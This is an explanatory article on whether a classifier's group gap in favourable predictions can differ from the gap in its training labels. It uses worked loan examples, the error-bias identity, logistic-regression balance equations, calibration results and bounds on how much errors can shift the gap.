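# Can a classifier discriminate more or less than its training data?

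## How is discrimination measured in data and in a model?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts people or things into categories by a rule learned from past examples. Banks use classifiers to judge loan applications, employers use them to screen candidates, and courts in the United States use them to estimate who is likely to be arrested again. The past examples often show one group faring worse than another, such as women receiving fewer loans than men or Black applicants getting fewer interviews than white ones. A classifier that learns from such records may repeat the difference, widen it, hide it or reverse it. Finding out which requires measuring the difference in both the records and the classifier's output. Researchers in this field usually use "discrimination" to mean a statistical difference between groups, which can have many causes and does not amount to a legal finding.

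### Ten loan applicants

In this fictitious example, a bank builds a classifier from several thousand old loan applications, the training data. It holds back ten other applications, five from women and five from men, as test data to check how the classifier does on people it did not learn from.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 52 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
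| Woman 2 | 38 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 4 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 5 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 1 | 61 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 | 55 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 3 | 47 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 4 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man 5 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Income and years in job are features, the facts available as input. The label is the recorded outcome or decision that the classifier learns to predict. Here it is a loan officer's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) distinguishes the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns records into a rule, from the model, the rule itself. Models commonly compute a score and predict 1 when the score passes a threshold. The model here uses income as the score and 40,000 as the threshold, and it has no access to the applicant's sex.

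The model agrees with the loan officer on eight of the ten applicants. Woman 2 is a false negative because the officer approved her and the model does not. Man 4 is a false positive because the officer refused him and the model approves him. "False" means only that the prediction differs from the label, which may itself be wrong.

Commercial systems also have features, labels and a decision threshold. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies about four million job applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, the features describe how they played, and the system recommends applicants whom the model scores above 0.5. For each role, the vendor labels at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model therefore learns to identify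 applicants who resemble current employees, and these may or may not be the applicants who would do the job well.

### The label gap and the prediction gap

Call women the protected group, the group whose treatment is in question, and men the comparison group. The label gap is the comparison group's rate of favourable labels minus the protected group's. The prediction gap is the same difference with predictions in place of labels:

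label gap = P(label = 1 | comparison group) − P(label = 1 | protected group)

prediction gap = P(prediction = 1 | comparison group) − P(prediction = 1 | protected group)

The loan officer approved three of five men and two of five women, so the label gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model approves four men and one woman, so the prediction gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The whole increase comes from the model's two mistakes, which are approving a man the officer rejected and rejecting a woman the officer approved. A general formula relates any change in the gap to the groups' errors in the same way.

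The measures of discrimination in the data and in the model must cover the same people. In *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) build a "predicted data set" by replacing the labels with the model's predictions, leaving the rest of each record unchanged, and then calculate the difference again. If the bank instead compared last year's approvals with the model's decisions on this year's applicants, the difference might change only because different people had applied.

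Sample size also affects how closely the gap in a random sample matches the gap in the population. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) derives a bound on the difference between the two. With 1,000 people in each group, there is at least a 97% probability that the difference is within 0.1. With ten, the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is looser for the gap in a model's predictions on its training data, because the model depends on those same records.

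The order of subtraction is a convention. If the comparison group comes first, a positive gap means the protected group does worse. Zhang and colleagues use this order and call the measure the risk difference. Liu and colleagues subtract the other way and would report the bank's figures as −0.2 and −0.6. The sign also flips when 1 stands for an unwelcome outcome, such as a prediction that a pedestrian is carrying contraband. Žliobaitė notes that the question of discrimination only arises when one outcome is better to receive than another.

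Starting from the bank's label gap of 0.2, a model can do four things:

- Reproduction leaves the gap as it was: the model approves three men and two women, 0.2 again.
- Amplification gives a larger gap with the same sign: four men and one woman, 0.6.
- Masking gives a smaller one: two men and two women, 0. The word also covers an overall figure that conceals larger gaps in subgroups.
- Reversal favours the group that the data, or the people who produced the data, disfavoured: two men and three women, −0.2.

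Where the labels show no gap to begin with, any gap in the predictions is new.

None of these figures proves that group membership caused anything. Zhang and colleagues work out when a difference in rates equals the total causal effect of group membership. Nothing else in the causal model may influence which group a person belongs to, and the unrecorded influences on the variables must be independent of one another. These are strong assumptions to make about lending records. Even if they hold, the total effect covers every route by which group membership affects the outcome, including a route through occupation, which some people would consider a legitimate reason for the difference.

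### What to hold constant

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the answer depends entirely on this choice. Among 125 people, 10 of the 50 women and 15 of the 75 men have high incomes. Both rates are 20%, so the gap is 0. Liu and colleagues then split the same people by employment sector.

| | Women with high income | Men with high income | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 of 50 (20.0%) | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 0 |
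| Sector 1 | 9 of 29 (31.0%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) | −0.22 |
| Sector 0 | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 12 of 42 (28.6%) | 0.24 |

Women do much better than men in one sector and much worse in the other. The paper's score for a data set, which averages the sector gaps weighted by sector size, is still about 0.01 because the gaps nearly cancel. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes when the data are split or merged.

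Holding a characteristic constant when comparing groups can help reveal discrimination, but it can also hide it. Liu and colleagues favour the finer comparison because comparing chief executives with kitchen hands reveals little about unequal pay. But the characteristic held constant can itself be the means of exclusion. Žliobaitė recalls that banks used to refuse loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods, which had far more non-white inhabitants than average. Within any one neighbourhood, white and non-white applicants received the same answer, so an analyst who holds neighbourhood constant finds no gap. Žliobaitė argues that differences between groups may be only as large as their other characteristics justify, but acknowledges that it is very hard to decide how large a difference they justify. That decision requires a judgement about the characteristic that an analyst cannot derive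 from the data.

Liu and colleagues held more and more characteristics constant in four data sets, which covered incomes in the United States and Canada, credit in Germany and reoffending in the United States. The average discrimination score fell, and the groups became tiny and their scores erratic. The worst group in the German data contained five people. All three on one side of the comparison had the favourable outcome and neither of the two on the other side did, which gave the largest possible score, 1.

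US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so measuring it in the pymetrics data requires holding the job constant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. An earlier analysis by the vendor's own researchers also pooled all applications and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, however, 10.6% of them showed adverse impact against Black applicants, after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

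### Ratios and true positive rates

"Adverse impact" here refers to the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for concern. Bommasani and colleagues, following the federal guidance, also require the difference in rates to be statistically significant. The pooled pymetrics rates give a ratio of 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes.

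The ratio and the difference of selection rates can rank the same two cases in opposite order. Selection rates of 3% and 2% differ by only 0.01, but their ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 0.15, but their ratio of 0.83 passes.

A third measure looks only at people whose label is favourable. The true positive rate is the share of them for whom the model also predicts 1, and the gap between two groups' rates goes by the name of equal opportunity difference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses all three measures side by side. The ten loan applicants show how they part company:

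| Model | Prediction gap | Impact ratio | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Approves incomes above 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Approves two men and two women, all with label 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |

The model that copies the loan officer fails the four-fifths threshold but has no gap in true positive rates. The model that approves equal numbers of men and women has a perfect ratio, but its true positive rate is lower for men, because it approves both women the officer approved and only two of the three men.

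Researchers disagree about what counts as unequal treatment, and their vocabulary obscures the disagreement. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that "bias" had two separate meanings: a model performing unevenly across groups, and predictions that vary with group membership. Several papers cited one kind of bias as their motivation but then studied the other. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law-review article on criminal risk assessment, Mayson (2019) lists seven ways to define equality in a model's outputs, some of them mutually exclusive, and finds that the law offers no useful guidance on which to prioritize.

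The plain difference in rates is useful for comparing a model with its data because it can be calculated from either the labels or the predictions. A true positive rate cannot be calculated from the records alone because it requires both.

### "Bias in, bias out"

The popular view of how data affects a model is a variation on "garbage in, garbage out", the programmers' saying that results are only as good as the input. In September 2016, *Algorithm and blues* (2016), a Nature editorial on big-data algorithms, used "Bias in, bias out" as a subheading. Mayson credits Maron Deering with suggesting the title of the law-review article that same year. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) uses the phrase "discrimination-in, discrimination-out" and describes the best classifier that unlimited data could produce as a perfect mirror of the process behind the data.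 But it adds that an unrepresentative sample can make a classifier discriminate even if that process was free of bias.

Mayson also uses the mirror metaphor, but to make a different argument. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast will predict more arrests of Black people, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, so neither cleaner inputs nor a better algorithm would remove it.

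The best-known statement that bias is a data problem came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, in June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote on Twitter, explaining that the training photographs showed mainly white people and that the same system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was his main opponent in the dispute that followed. LeCun's example is an odd one for his claim because, by his account, the photographs were mainly of white people but the tool made everyone look white, so the output was more lopsided than the data.

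Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, documents the exchange and argues that bias can enter when people choose the problem, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use, as well as when they collect the data. One of Stinson's cases involves no faulty data. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, gives more practical reasons for rejecting the belief that a model "merely reflects" its data. Some designs do less harm than others, and repairing the data is costly and requires knowing in advance which characteristics matter and having them on record.

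In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) call the slogan in their title folk wisdom and show that it can fail. Predictions may inherit the bias in the records or reverse it, depending on how biased decision-makers shaped those records and which label the model learns. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that makes no errors has exactly the same gap as its data, and that for every other model the two gaps are independent. The first claim is true by arithmetic, but the second is too strong, because a model that makes few errors in either group must have a gap close to that of its data.

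## When does a model reproduce the gap exactly?

A model that makes no errors has the same gap as its labels, as Liu and colleagues prove by counting. In any group, the people for whom a model predicts 1 are those with label 1 whom it classifies correctly, plus those with label 0 whom it classifies wrongly. If there are no errors, these are exactly the people with label 1. Each group's rate of favourable predictions then equals its rate of favourable labels, so the difference between the groups is also the same. In the paper's example, one of six women and six of eight men have the favourable label, so the labels and an error-free model both have a gap of 6/8 − 1/6 = 0.58.

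The argument holds for any subset of the people, because a perfect model makes no errors in any subset. In the earlier example of 125 people in two employment sectors, a perfect model would reproduce both the overall gap of 0 and the large, opposite gaps within the sectors.

### What "perfect" leaves open

A model that predicts every label correctly for one set of people reproduces the gap for that set, but may not for others. For example, a rule that approves women with incomes above 36,000 and men with incomes above 45,000 matches the loan officer's decisions on all ten applicants in the bank example. It therefore reproduces the gap of 0.2, but it may well be wrong about an eleventh applicant. A large neural network can have enough parameters to memorise the label of every person in its training data. The extreme case is a lookup table that returns the recorded label for everyone in the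 training data and 0 for everyone else. It reproduces the label gap exactly on the training data, but its gap on new applicants is zero because they all get a 0.

How much a model's gap on the training data can differ from its gap among new people depends partly on how many models the learning algorithm could have chosen. Zhang and colleagues derive a guarantee for samples of 1,000 people in each group, but it no longer holds if the algorithm picks from as few as ten candidates. With a million candidates, the same guarantee requires about 6,500 people in each group. The bound is useless for a network that could have memorised any labels.

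Zhang and colleagues also simulated a population modelled on US census income data, with a label gap of 0.130. When decision trees were trained on 500 people, their predictions had an average gap of 0.145 on the training data and 0.139 in the population. With 10,000 people, both figures were 0.138. More data brought the two prediction gaps together, but they stayed above the label gap.

A model can rarely classify new people perfectly. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) point out in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, that the available features almost never determine the outcome completely. If two applicants have identical features but different labels, any model that uses only those features gets at least one of them wrong.

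A perfect model also copies any prejudice in its labels. Suppose the loan officer refused Woman 3 but would have approved a man with the same record. If the model also refuses her, its prediction counts as correct because it matches the label.

### Errors that cancel

A model can make many mistakes and still reproduce the gap. Each false positive adds one person to a group's favourable predictions and each false negative removes one. The gap therefore survives whenever false positives minus false negatives, as a share of the group, come to the same figure in both groups. This is a special case of the identity that Zhang and colleagues prove for errors in general. Here is an invented example:

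| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Label 1 | 40 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| False positives | 20 | 50 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| False positives minus false negatives | 10 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Prediction 1 | 50 (50%) | 140 (70%) |

The model is wrong about 110 of the 300 applicants, including 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap is 0.2 in both the training data and the model's predictions.

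Although the gap is unchanged, the model approves 50 of the 80 men whom the officer refused (63%) but only 20 of the 60 women he refused (33%). The impact ratio also rises from 0.67 to 0.71, because both approval rates rise by ten percentage points. A model with no errors would have left the ratio unchanged. The errors may also balance across all women and all men without balancing within any single branch of the bank.

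A model with balanced errors reproduces whatever gap the labels had, so balanced errors don't show that a model is fair. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply their test to the sum of the label gap and the error bias, and a small value of either one alone is not enough to pass.

### Average scores

Many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The corresponding gap is the comparison group's average score minus the protected group's. If the average score in each group equals that group's label rate, the gap in average scores equals the label gap, even if every individual score is poor. (Turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions can change the gap a great deal.)

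The gap in average scores equals the label gap if and only if the average score misses the average label by the same amount and in the same direction in both groups. This is the counterpart of balanced errors. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on clinical risk models, measures this miscalibration in a subgroup as the average observed outcome minus the average predicted risk.

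Logistic regression, a standard method for producing scores, gets both averages right on its training data under certain conditions. The model is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × group + c × feature

Here "group" is an indicator equal to 1 for men and 0 for women, and a is the intercept, a constant that applies to everyone. Further features would each add a term like the last one. Training chooses the coefficients that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the labels actually recorded. It is easier to work with its logarithm:

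sum over everyone of [label × log(score) + (1 − label) × log(1 − score)]

Substituting the formula for the score turns each person's term into label × z − log(1 + e^z). The derivative of this with respect to z is label − score. At the maximum, a small change in a or in b must leave the total unchanged, which gives two equations:

- From a: the sum of (label − score) over everyone is 0.
- From b: the sum of (label − score) over men is 0, since the indicator removes women from the sum.

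Subtracting the second sum from the first shows that the sum over women is also 0. Dividing each group's sum by the group's size shows that the average score equals the label rate among women and among men.

This derivation holds even if the model does not correctly describe how the labels arose. *Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) relies on the same equations to estimate average outcomes in each arm of a medical trial, even when the regression is wrong. Insurers also care about these equations because they want premiums to add up to claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn and notes that it holds at every level of a categorical variable in the model, such as each region or occupation.

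The one technical exception occurs when the features separate the labels completely, as sex and income do for the ten loan applicants. The likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficients grow and never reaches a maximum. But the scores approach the labels, so the model still reproduces the gap in the limit.

### When the averages come apart

Leaving out the group indicator removes the second equation. In another invented set of 200 applicants, the bank has a single feature, whether the applicant has been in the job for more than five years:

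| | Women approved | Men approved | Approval rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years | 20 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 65% |
| Five years or less | 10 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 25% |
| All | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 45% |

The label gap is 0.30. A logistic regression with an intercept and this one feature predicts 0.65 for everyone with long service and 0.25 for everyone else. The average prediction is 0.41 for women and 0.49 for men, a gap of 0.08. The overall average is still right because the model overestimates women by as much as it underestimates men. If the officer had approved women more often than men with the same length of service, leaving out the indicator would have widened the gap.

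The damage from removing the group variable depends on how well the remaining features reveal the group. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict incomes above $50,000. They sorted people into ten bands by score and compared the share of high earners in each band by sex and by race. Removing the group variable made the scores only slightly less accurate by group, and the 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because small differences in the same direction in every band could add up to a difference in the averages. The remaining features also included marital status and occupation, which reveal a good deal about sex.

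Analysts often penalize large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise, and this has a similar effect. Suppose training subtracts λ × |b| from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the penalty's strength. While b is positive, the men's labels must then sum to λ more than their scores, and the women's scores must sum to λ more than their labels. In the 200-applicant example, with the indicator restored, λ = 5 lowers the men's average score from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises the women's from 0.30 to 0.35, so the gap falls to 0.20. Once λ reaches 11, b is zero and the gap is 0.08, the same as if the bank had never recorded sex. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt found that strengthening a penalty of this type, or removing features, made their scores less accurate overall and less consistent between groups.

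Other kinds of model may not reproduce the gap exactly, even on their training data. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer compared several models of workers' compensation claims, which averaged about 13,000. A Poisson regression, which satisfies the same kind of equations as logistic regression, had an average error of zero for each sex on the training data. Boosted decision trees predicted too little for women and too much for men, even after a correction that made the total right. For each sex, the total error divided by the number of claims from both sexes was 284.

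On claims held back for testing, the Poisson regression was no longer exact, and overestimated by 105 for women and 20 for men on the same scale. This is ordinary sampling error. A change in the population can cause larger errors. If the bank hires a new loan officer who approves men and women equally often, the old model will still give the same applicants average scores 0.30 apart. If the officer stays but different people apply, the averages will be right only if the model has captured how the officer decides, which satisfying the equations does not guarantee. Using a model can also change the outcomes. If doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk and the treatment works, a model that was accurate without treatment will appear to overestimate risk.

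### Calibration within groups

A score is calibrated within a group if, among members with any given score, the share with label 1 equals that score. For example, 70% of the women who score 0.7 have label 1. Averaging over all the scores shows that the group's average score equals its label rate, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) observes. If the score is calibrated within both groups, the gap between their average scores therefore equals the gap between their label rates.

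A model's average score for a group can be right even when the individual scores are wrong. Suppose half the women score 0.2 and half score 0.6, but 40% of each half have label 1. The average score of 0.4 matches the share of women with label 1, but both scores are wrong. The equations of logistic regression guarantee only that the average is right.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show when ordinary training also produces calibration. Their theorem uses the excess loss, which is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best possible score based on both the features and the group. For squared error, the average calibration error within groups is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.0001 limits the calibration error to 0.04, but an excess of 0.01 allows 0.4, which is a very weak limit. They also construct cases in which the calibration error shrinks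 no faster than the square root of the excess loss. To keep the excess loss small in practice, a model needs enough data, enough flexibility and features that roughly reveal the group. Analysts can also correct the scores after training. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) does this for motor insurance by adjusting premiums within groups.

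A calibrated score can still predict very poorly. In the 200-applicant example, a model that uses only the applicant's sex would give every woman 0.30 and every man 0.60. It would be calibrated within both groups and reproduce the gap exactly, but it would not distinguish between applicants of the same sex.

It also gives men higher scores than women with the same label. Any imperfect score that reproduces a nonzero gap must give the two groups different average scores for at least one label. Suppose instead that the average score is m1 for people with label 1 and m0 for people with label 0, in both groups. A group with label rate p then has an average score of p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0, so the gap in average scores is the label gap multiplied by (m1 − m0). If the two gaps are equal and not zero, m1 − m0 must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with label 1 must score 1 and everyone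 with label 0 must score 0.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for calibrated scores. Their result helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the score's developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Smola and Smola note that the theorem needs only a weaker condition than calibration, which is that the average score misses the label rate by the same amount in each group. This is also the condition for reproducing the gap.

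*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how large these differences must be for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. Its identity adds up the differences in label rate between groups at the same score and the differences in average score between groups with the same label. Each difference is weighted by how many people it concerns and how evenly the groups are mixed among them. The total equals the mean squared error multiplied by the difference between men's share of the approved applicants and their share of the refused. For the model that uses only sex, this is 0.225 × (0.667 − 0.364) = 0.068, all of which comes from men scoring 0.30 higher than women with the same label. A more accurate calibrated score for the same applicants would have a smaller total, and a perfect score would have a total of zero.

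## How far can errors move the gap?

A yes-or-no model's predictions differ from the labels only where it makes an error, so its errors account for the whole difference between the prediction gap and the label gap. Zhang and colleagues prove, using only counting, that this difference equals a single quantity, the error bias.

### The error-bias identity

In any group, the people with label 1 are those whose label and prediction are both 1, plus the false negatives. The people with prediction 1 are those with both values at 1, plus the false positives. Dividing by the size of the group gives two equations:

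label rate = share with both at 1 + share of false negatives

prediction rate = share with both at 1 + share of false positives

Subtracting the first from the second removes the term they have in common. With FP and FN for the two kinds of error, each as a share of the group:

prediction rate − label rate = FP − FN

This holds in each group separately. Subtracting the protected group's equation from the comparison group's gives the identity:

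prediction gap − label gap = (FP − FN in the comparison group) − (FP − FN in the protected group)

The right-hand side is the error bias. The bank's model made one false positive among five men and one false negative among five women, so FP − FN is 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women. The error bias is therefore 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, which equals the increase from a label gap of 0.2 to a prediction gap of 0.6.

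Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive the same identity for software that marks school science tests, then rearrange it:

error bias = (FP in the comparison group − FP in the protected group) + (FN in the protected group − FN in the comparison group)

A classifier widens the gap when it wrongly approves members of the comparison group or wrongly refuses members of the protected group. The opposite errors narrow it.

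Zhang and colleagues state the identity for training data, but it holds for any set of people who have both labels and predictions, including test data or the people at a single branch of the bank. It holds regardless of how the model works or whether the labels are fair, but it doesn't explain why the model made those particular errors.

### Shares of the group, not the usual error rates

The FP and FN in the identity are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in a group, each divided by the size of the whole group. They are easy to confuse with the false positive rate and false negative rate that most evaluations publish, which divide by the number of people with label 0 and label 1, respectively. Zhang and colleagues' definition, "percentages of false positives on data" from each group, is ambiguous, but their proof divides by the size of the whole group.

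In the bank example, the usual error rates produce an impossible prediction gap. The officer refused two men, and the model approves one of them, so the false positive rate for men is 0.5. The officer approved two women, and the model refuses one, so the false negative rate for women is 0.5. The other two rates are 0. Putting these numbers into the identity gives an error bias of 1.0 and a prediction gap of 1.2, but two proportions cannot differ by more than 1.

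To convert, multiply the false positive rate by the share of the group with label 0, and the false negative rate by the share with label 1. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, write the prediction gap directly in terms of the usual rates. In the vocabulary used here, with TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the gap is the sum of three terms:

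- the comparison group's label rate × (its TPR − the protected group's TPR)
- (1 − the comparison group's label rate) × (its FPR − the protected group's FPR)
- the label gap × (the protected group's TPR − the protected group's FPR)

For the bank, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, as before.

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, only the last term remains. The prediction gap is then the label gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1 for any imperfect model. Smola and Smola obtain the same split for the whole distribution of a score. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have label 1, and the model approves 80% of the people with label 1 and 10% of the people with label 0, whatever their sex. With these equal error rates, the label gap of 0.2 shrinks to a prediction gap of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. An analyst who mistook the rates for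 shares would calculate an error bias of 0 and expect no change.

An error bias of 0 also does not imply equal error rates, as in the earlier example of balanced errors. Rivas and Frank construct cases in which the label rates and the prediction rates are equal across groups but the true positive rates differ by any amount up to 1. In the extreme case, half of each group has label 1, and the model is right about every man and wrong about every woman. It approves half the men and half the women, but none of the women it approves has label 1.

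### One error in a small group

Liu and colleagues give two examples in which a single error changes the gap a lot. The first uses the same six women and eight men as before, with a label gap of 6/8 − 1/6 = 0.58. A model classifies everyone correctly except the one woman with the favourable label. No woman gets a favourable prediction, so the gap rises to 6/8 − 0/6 = 0.75. The error bias is 1/6, or 0.17, although the model is right about 13 of the 14 people.

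An error changes the gap more when it occurs in a smaller group. With six women and eight men, a mistake about a woman moves this gap by 1/6, or about 0.17, and a mistake about a man moves it by 1/8, or 0.125. Liu and colleagues draw a decision boundary that selects three of the women and four of the men, which removes the gap. Any model with those totals must make at least four errors, because it selects two more women and two fewer men than are labelled positive.

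The second example starts with no gap at all. A model predicts each person's outcome from a record of high or low performance:

| Person | Performance | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | High | 1 | 1 |
| Woman 2 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Man 1 | Low | 1 | 0 |
| Man 2 | Low | 0 | 0 |

One of the two women and one of the two men have label 1. The model makes one error, a false negative for Man 1, so one woman and no men receive a favourable prediction. Liu and colleagues subtract the men's rate from the women's and report that the score rises from 0 to 0.5. If the women's rate is subtracted from the men's instead, the gap goes from 0 to −0.5, in favour of women. No rule based on performance alone could avoid this error without making others, because Man 1 has the same record as two people with label 0.

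### Are the two gaps independent?

Liu and colleagues conclude that an imperfect model's discrimination is "independent" of the discrimination in its training data, and that the error rate is irrelevant too. Their proof is a single case in which the model's score is supposedly 1, the maximum, whatever the labels are.

The case does not give that value. In the paper's notation, the model classifies every member of the protected group correctly and every member of the comparison group wrongly. If the protected group is women, the model selects women at their label rate, and it selects men at 1 minus their label rate. In the paper's order of subtraction, the score is:

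women's label rate − (1 − men's label rate) = women's label rate + men's label rate − 1

This equals 1 only if every woman and every man has label 1. For the 14 people it is 1/6 + 6/8 − 1 = −0.08. So the score in the printed case is usually not 1, and it depends on the labels, even though the case was meant to rule out that dependence.

A model that selects every woman and no men has a score of 1 in the paper's order, regardless of the labels, and a model that selects every man and no women has the largest possible gap in the other direction. Applied to the 14 people, the second model makes only three errors, one about a woman and two about men, but moves the gap from 0.58 to 1.

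The repaired proof supports only the claim that the label gap alone does not determine the prediction gap, which is weaker than the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw. The two gaps are not independent, because the error-bias identity relates them through the model's errors.

Their experiments on unaltered data fit this reading. They trained five kinds of model on each data set and calculated a score that averages the gap over people with similar jobs and education, then takes the value for the worst-affected protected attribute. On Canadian census data, where the labels scored 0.23, the five models had similar error rates, misclassifying 27% or 28% of people, but their scores ranged from 0 to 0.18. On US census data, all five models misclassified 19% of people and scored 0.15 or 0.16, close to the labels' 0.17, so their errors largely cancelled out in this average.

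### A limit on the shift

Liu and colleagues do not ask how far a given number of errors can move the gap. The identity supplies the answer. A group's error rate is FP + FN, the share of its members whom the model classifies wrongly. FP − FN cannot exceed this, and cannot fall below minus this. Each group's prediction rate therefore lies within that group's error rate of its label rate. The two groups can move in opposite directions, so the limits add:

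size of the shift in the gap ≤ comparison group's error rate + protected group's error rate

A model that is 99% accurate in both groups can therefore move the gap by at most 0.02. The shift reaches this limit when all errors in one group are false positives and all errors in the other are false negatives. The bank's model follows this pattern, misclassifying 20% of the men and 20% of the women, so it moves the gap by the full 0.4.

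In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the half of this result that covers shrinking a gap. They showed that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the label gap minus the prediction gap, with both gaps taken as absolute values. If a model selects the two groups at equal rates, the error rates must add up to at least the label gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the label gap or more. Their proof uses the same two steps, a limit for each group and then a sum, and the argument also works for a gap that grows.

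They also show that no tighter limit holds in general. If everyone in one group has label 1 and everyone in the other has label 0, a model that predicts the same label for everyone is wrong about all of one group and none of the other. The two groups' error rates add up to 1, and the gap also falls by 1, from 1 to 0.

Most models stay well inside the limit. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on US census records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than $50,000, a label gap of 0.197. The network was wrong about 15.7% of people, and the error rates for men and women added up to 0.275. Under the limit, the prediction gap could have been anywhere from −0.08 to 0.47, but it was 0.189. They then trained the network again with a penalty for internal features that revealed a person's sex. At one strength of the penalty, the gap fell to 0.032 while the overall error rate rose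 only to 16.6%, so the change came far more from how the errors were distributed than from the small increase in their number.

This experiment also shows why the overall error rate, the figure that developers usually publish, is a poor guide to the gap. The overall rate is an average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of the population:

overall error rate = comparison group's share × its error rate + protected group's share × its error rate

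Replacing both shares with the smaller one can only reduce the right-hand side. The overall error rate is therefore at least the smaller share multiplied by the sum of the two error rates. Dividing by the smaller share and combining the result with the first limit gives a second one:

size of the shift in the gap ≤ overall error rate / smaller group's share

With two groups of equal size, an overall error rate of 2% can move the gap by at most 0.04. With a small protected group, the same error rate can move it much further. For example, if 50 of 1,000 people are in the protected group and half of each group has label 1, the label gap is 0. If a model then makes 20 errors, all false negatives in the protected group, it selects 5 of the 50 people in that group (10%) and 475 of the other 950 (50%). The model is 98% accurate, but its gap is 0.40, which is the maximum for a 2% error rate when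 the protected group is 5% of the population (0.02 / 0.05).

The same number of errors could have had almost any smaller effect:

| Where the 20 errors fall | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|
| 20 false negatives in the protected group | +0.40 |
| 20 false positives in the protected group | −0.40 |
| 20 false positives in the comparison group | +0.02 |
| 1 false negative in the protected group and 19 in the comparison group | 0 |

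Zhao and Gordon likewise note that overall error can stay small even when the minority group's error is large. In this example, the model misclassifies 40% of the protected group and nobody else.

The second limit is often too loose to be informative. If the overall error rate is 10% and the protected group makes up 5% of the population, the limit is 2, but the gap always lies between −1 and 1. The labels also limit the effect of errors. A model can only produce false negatives among people with label 1, so if 4% of the protected group have that label, false negatives in the group can add at most 0.04 to the gap.

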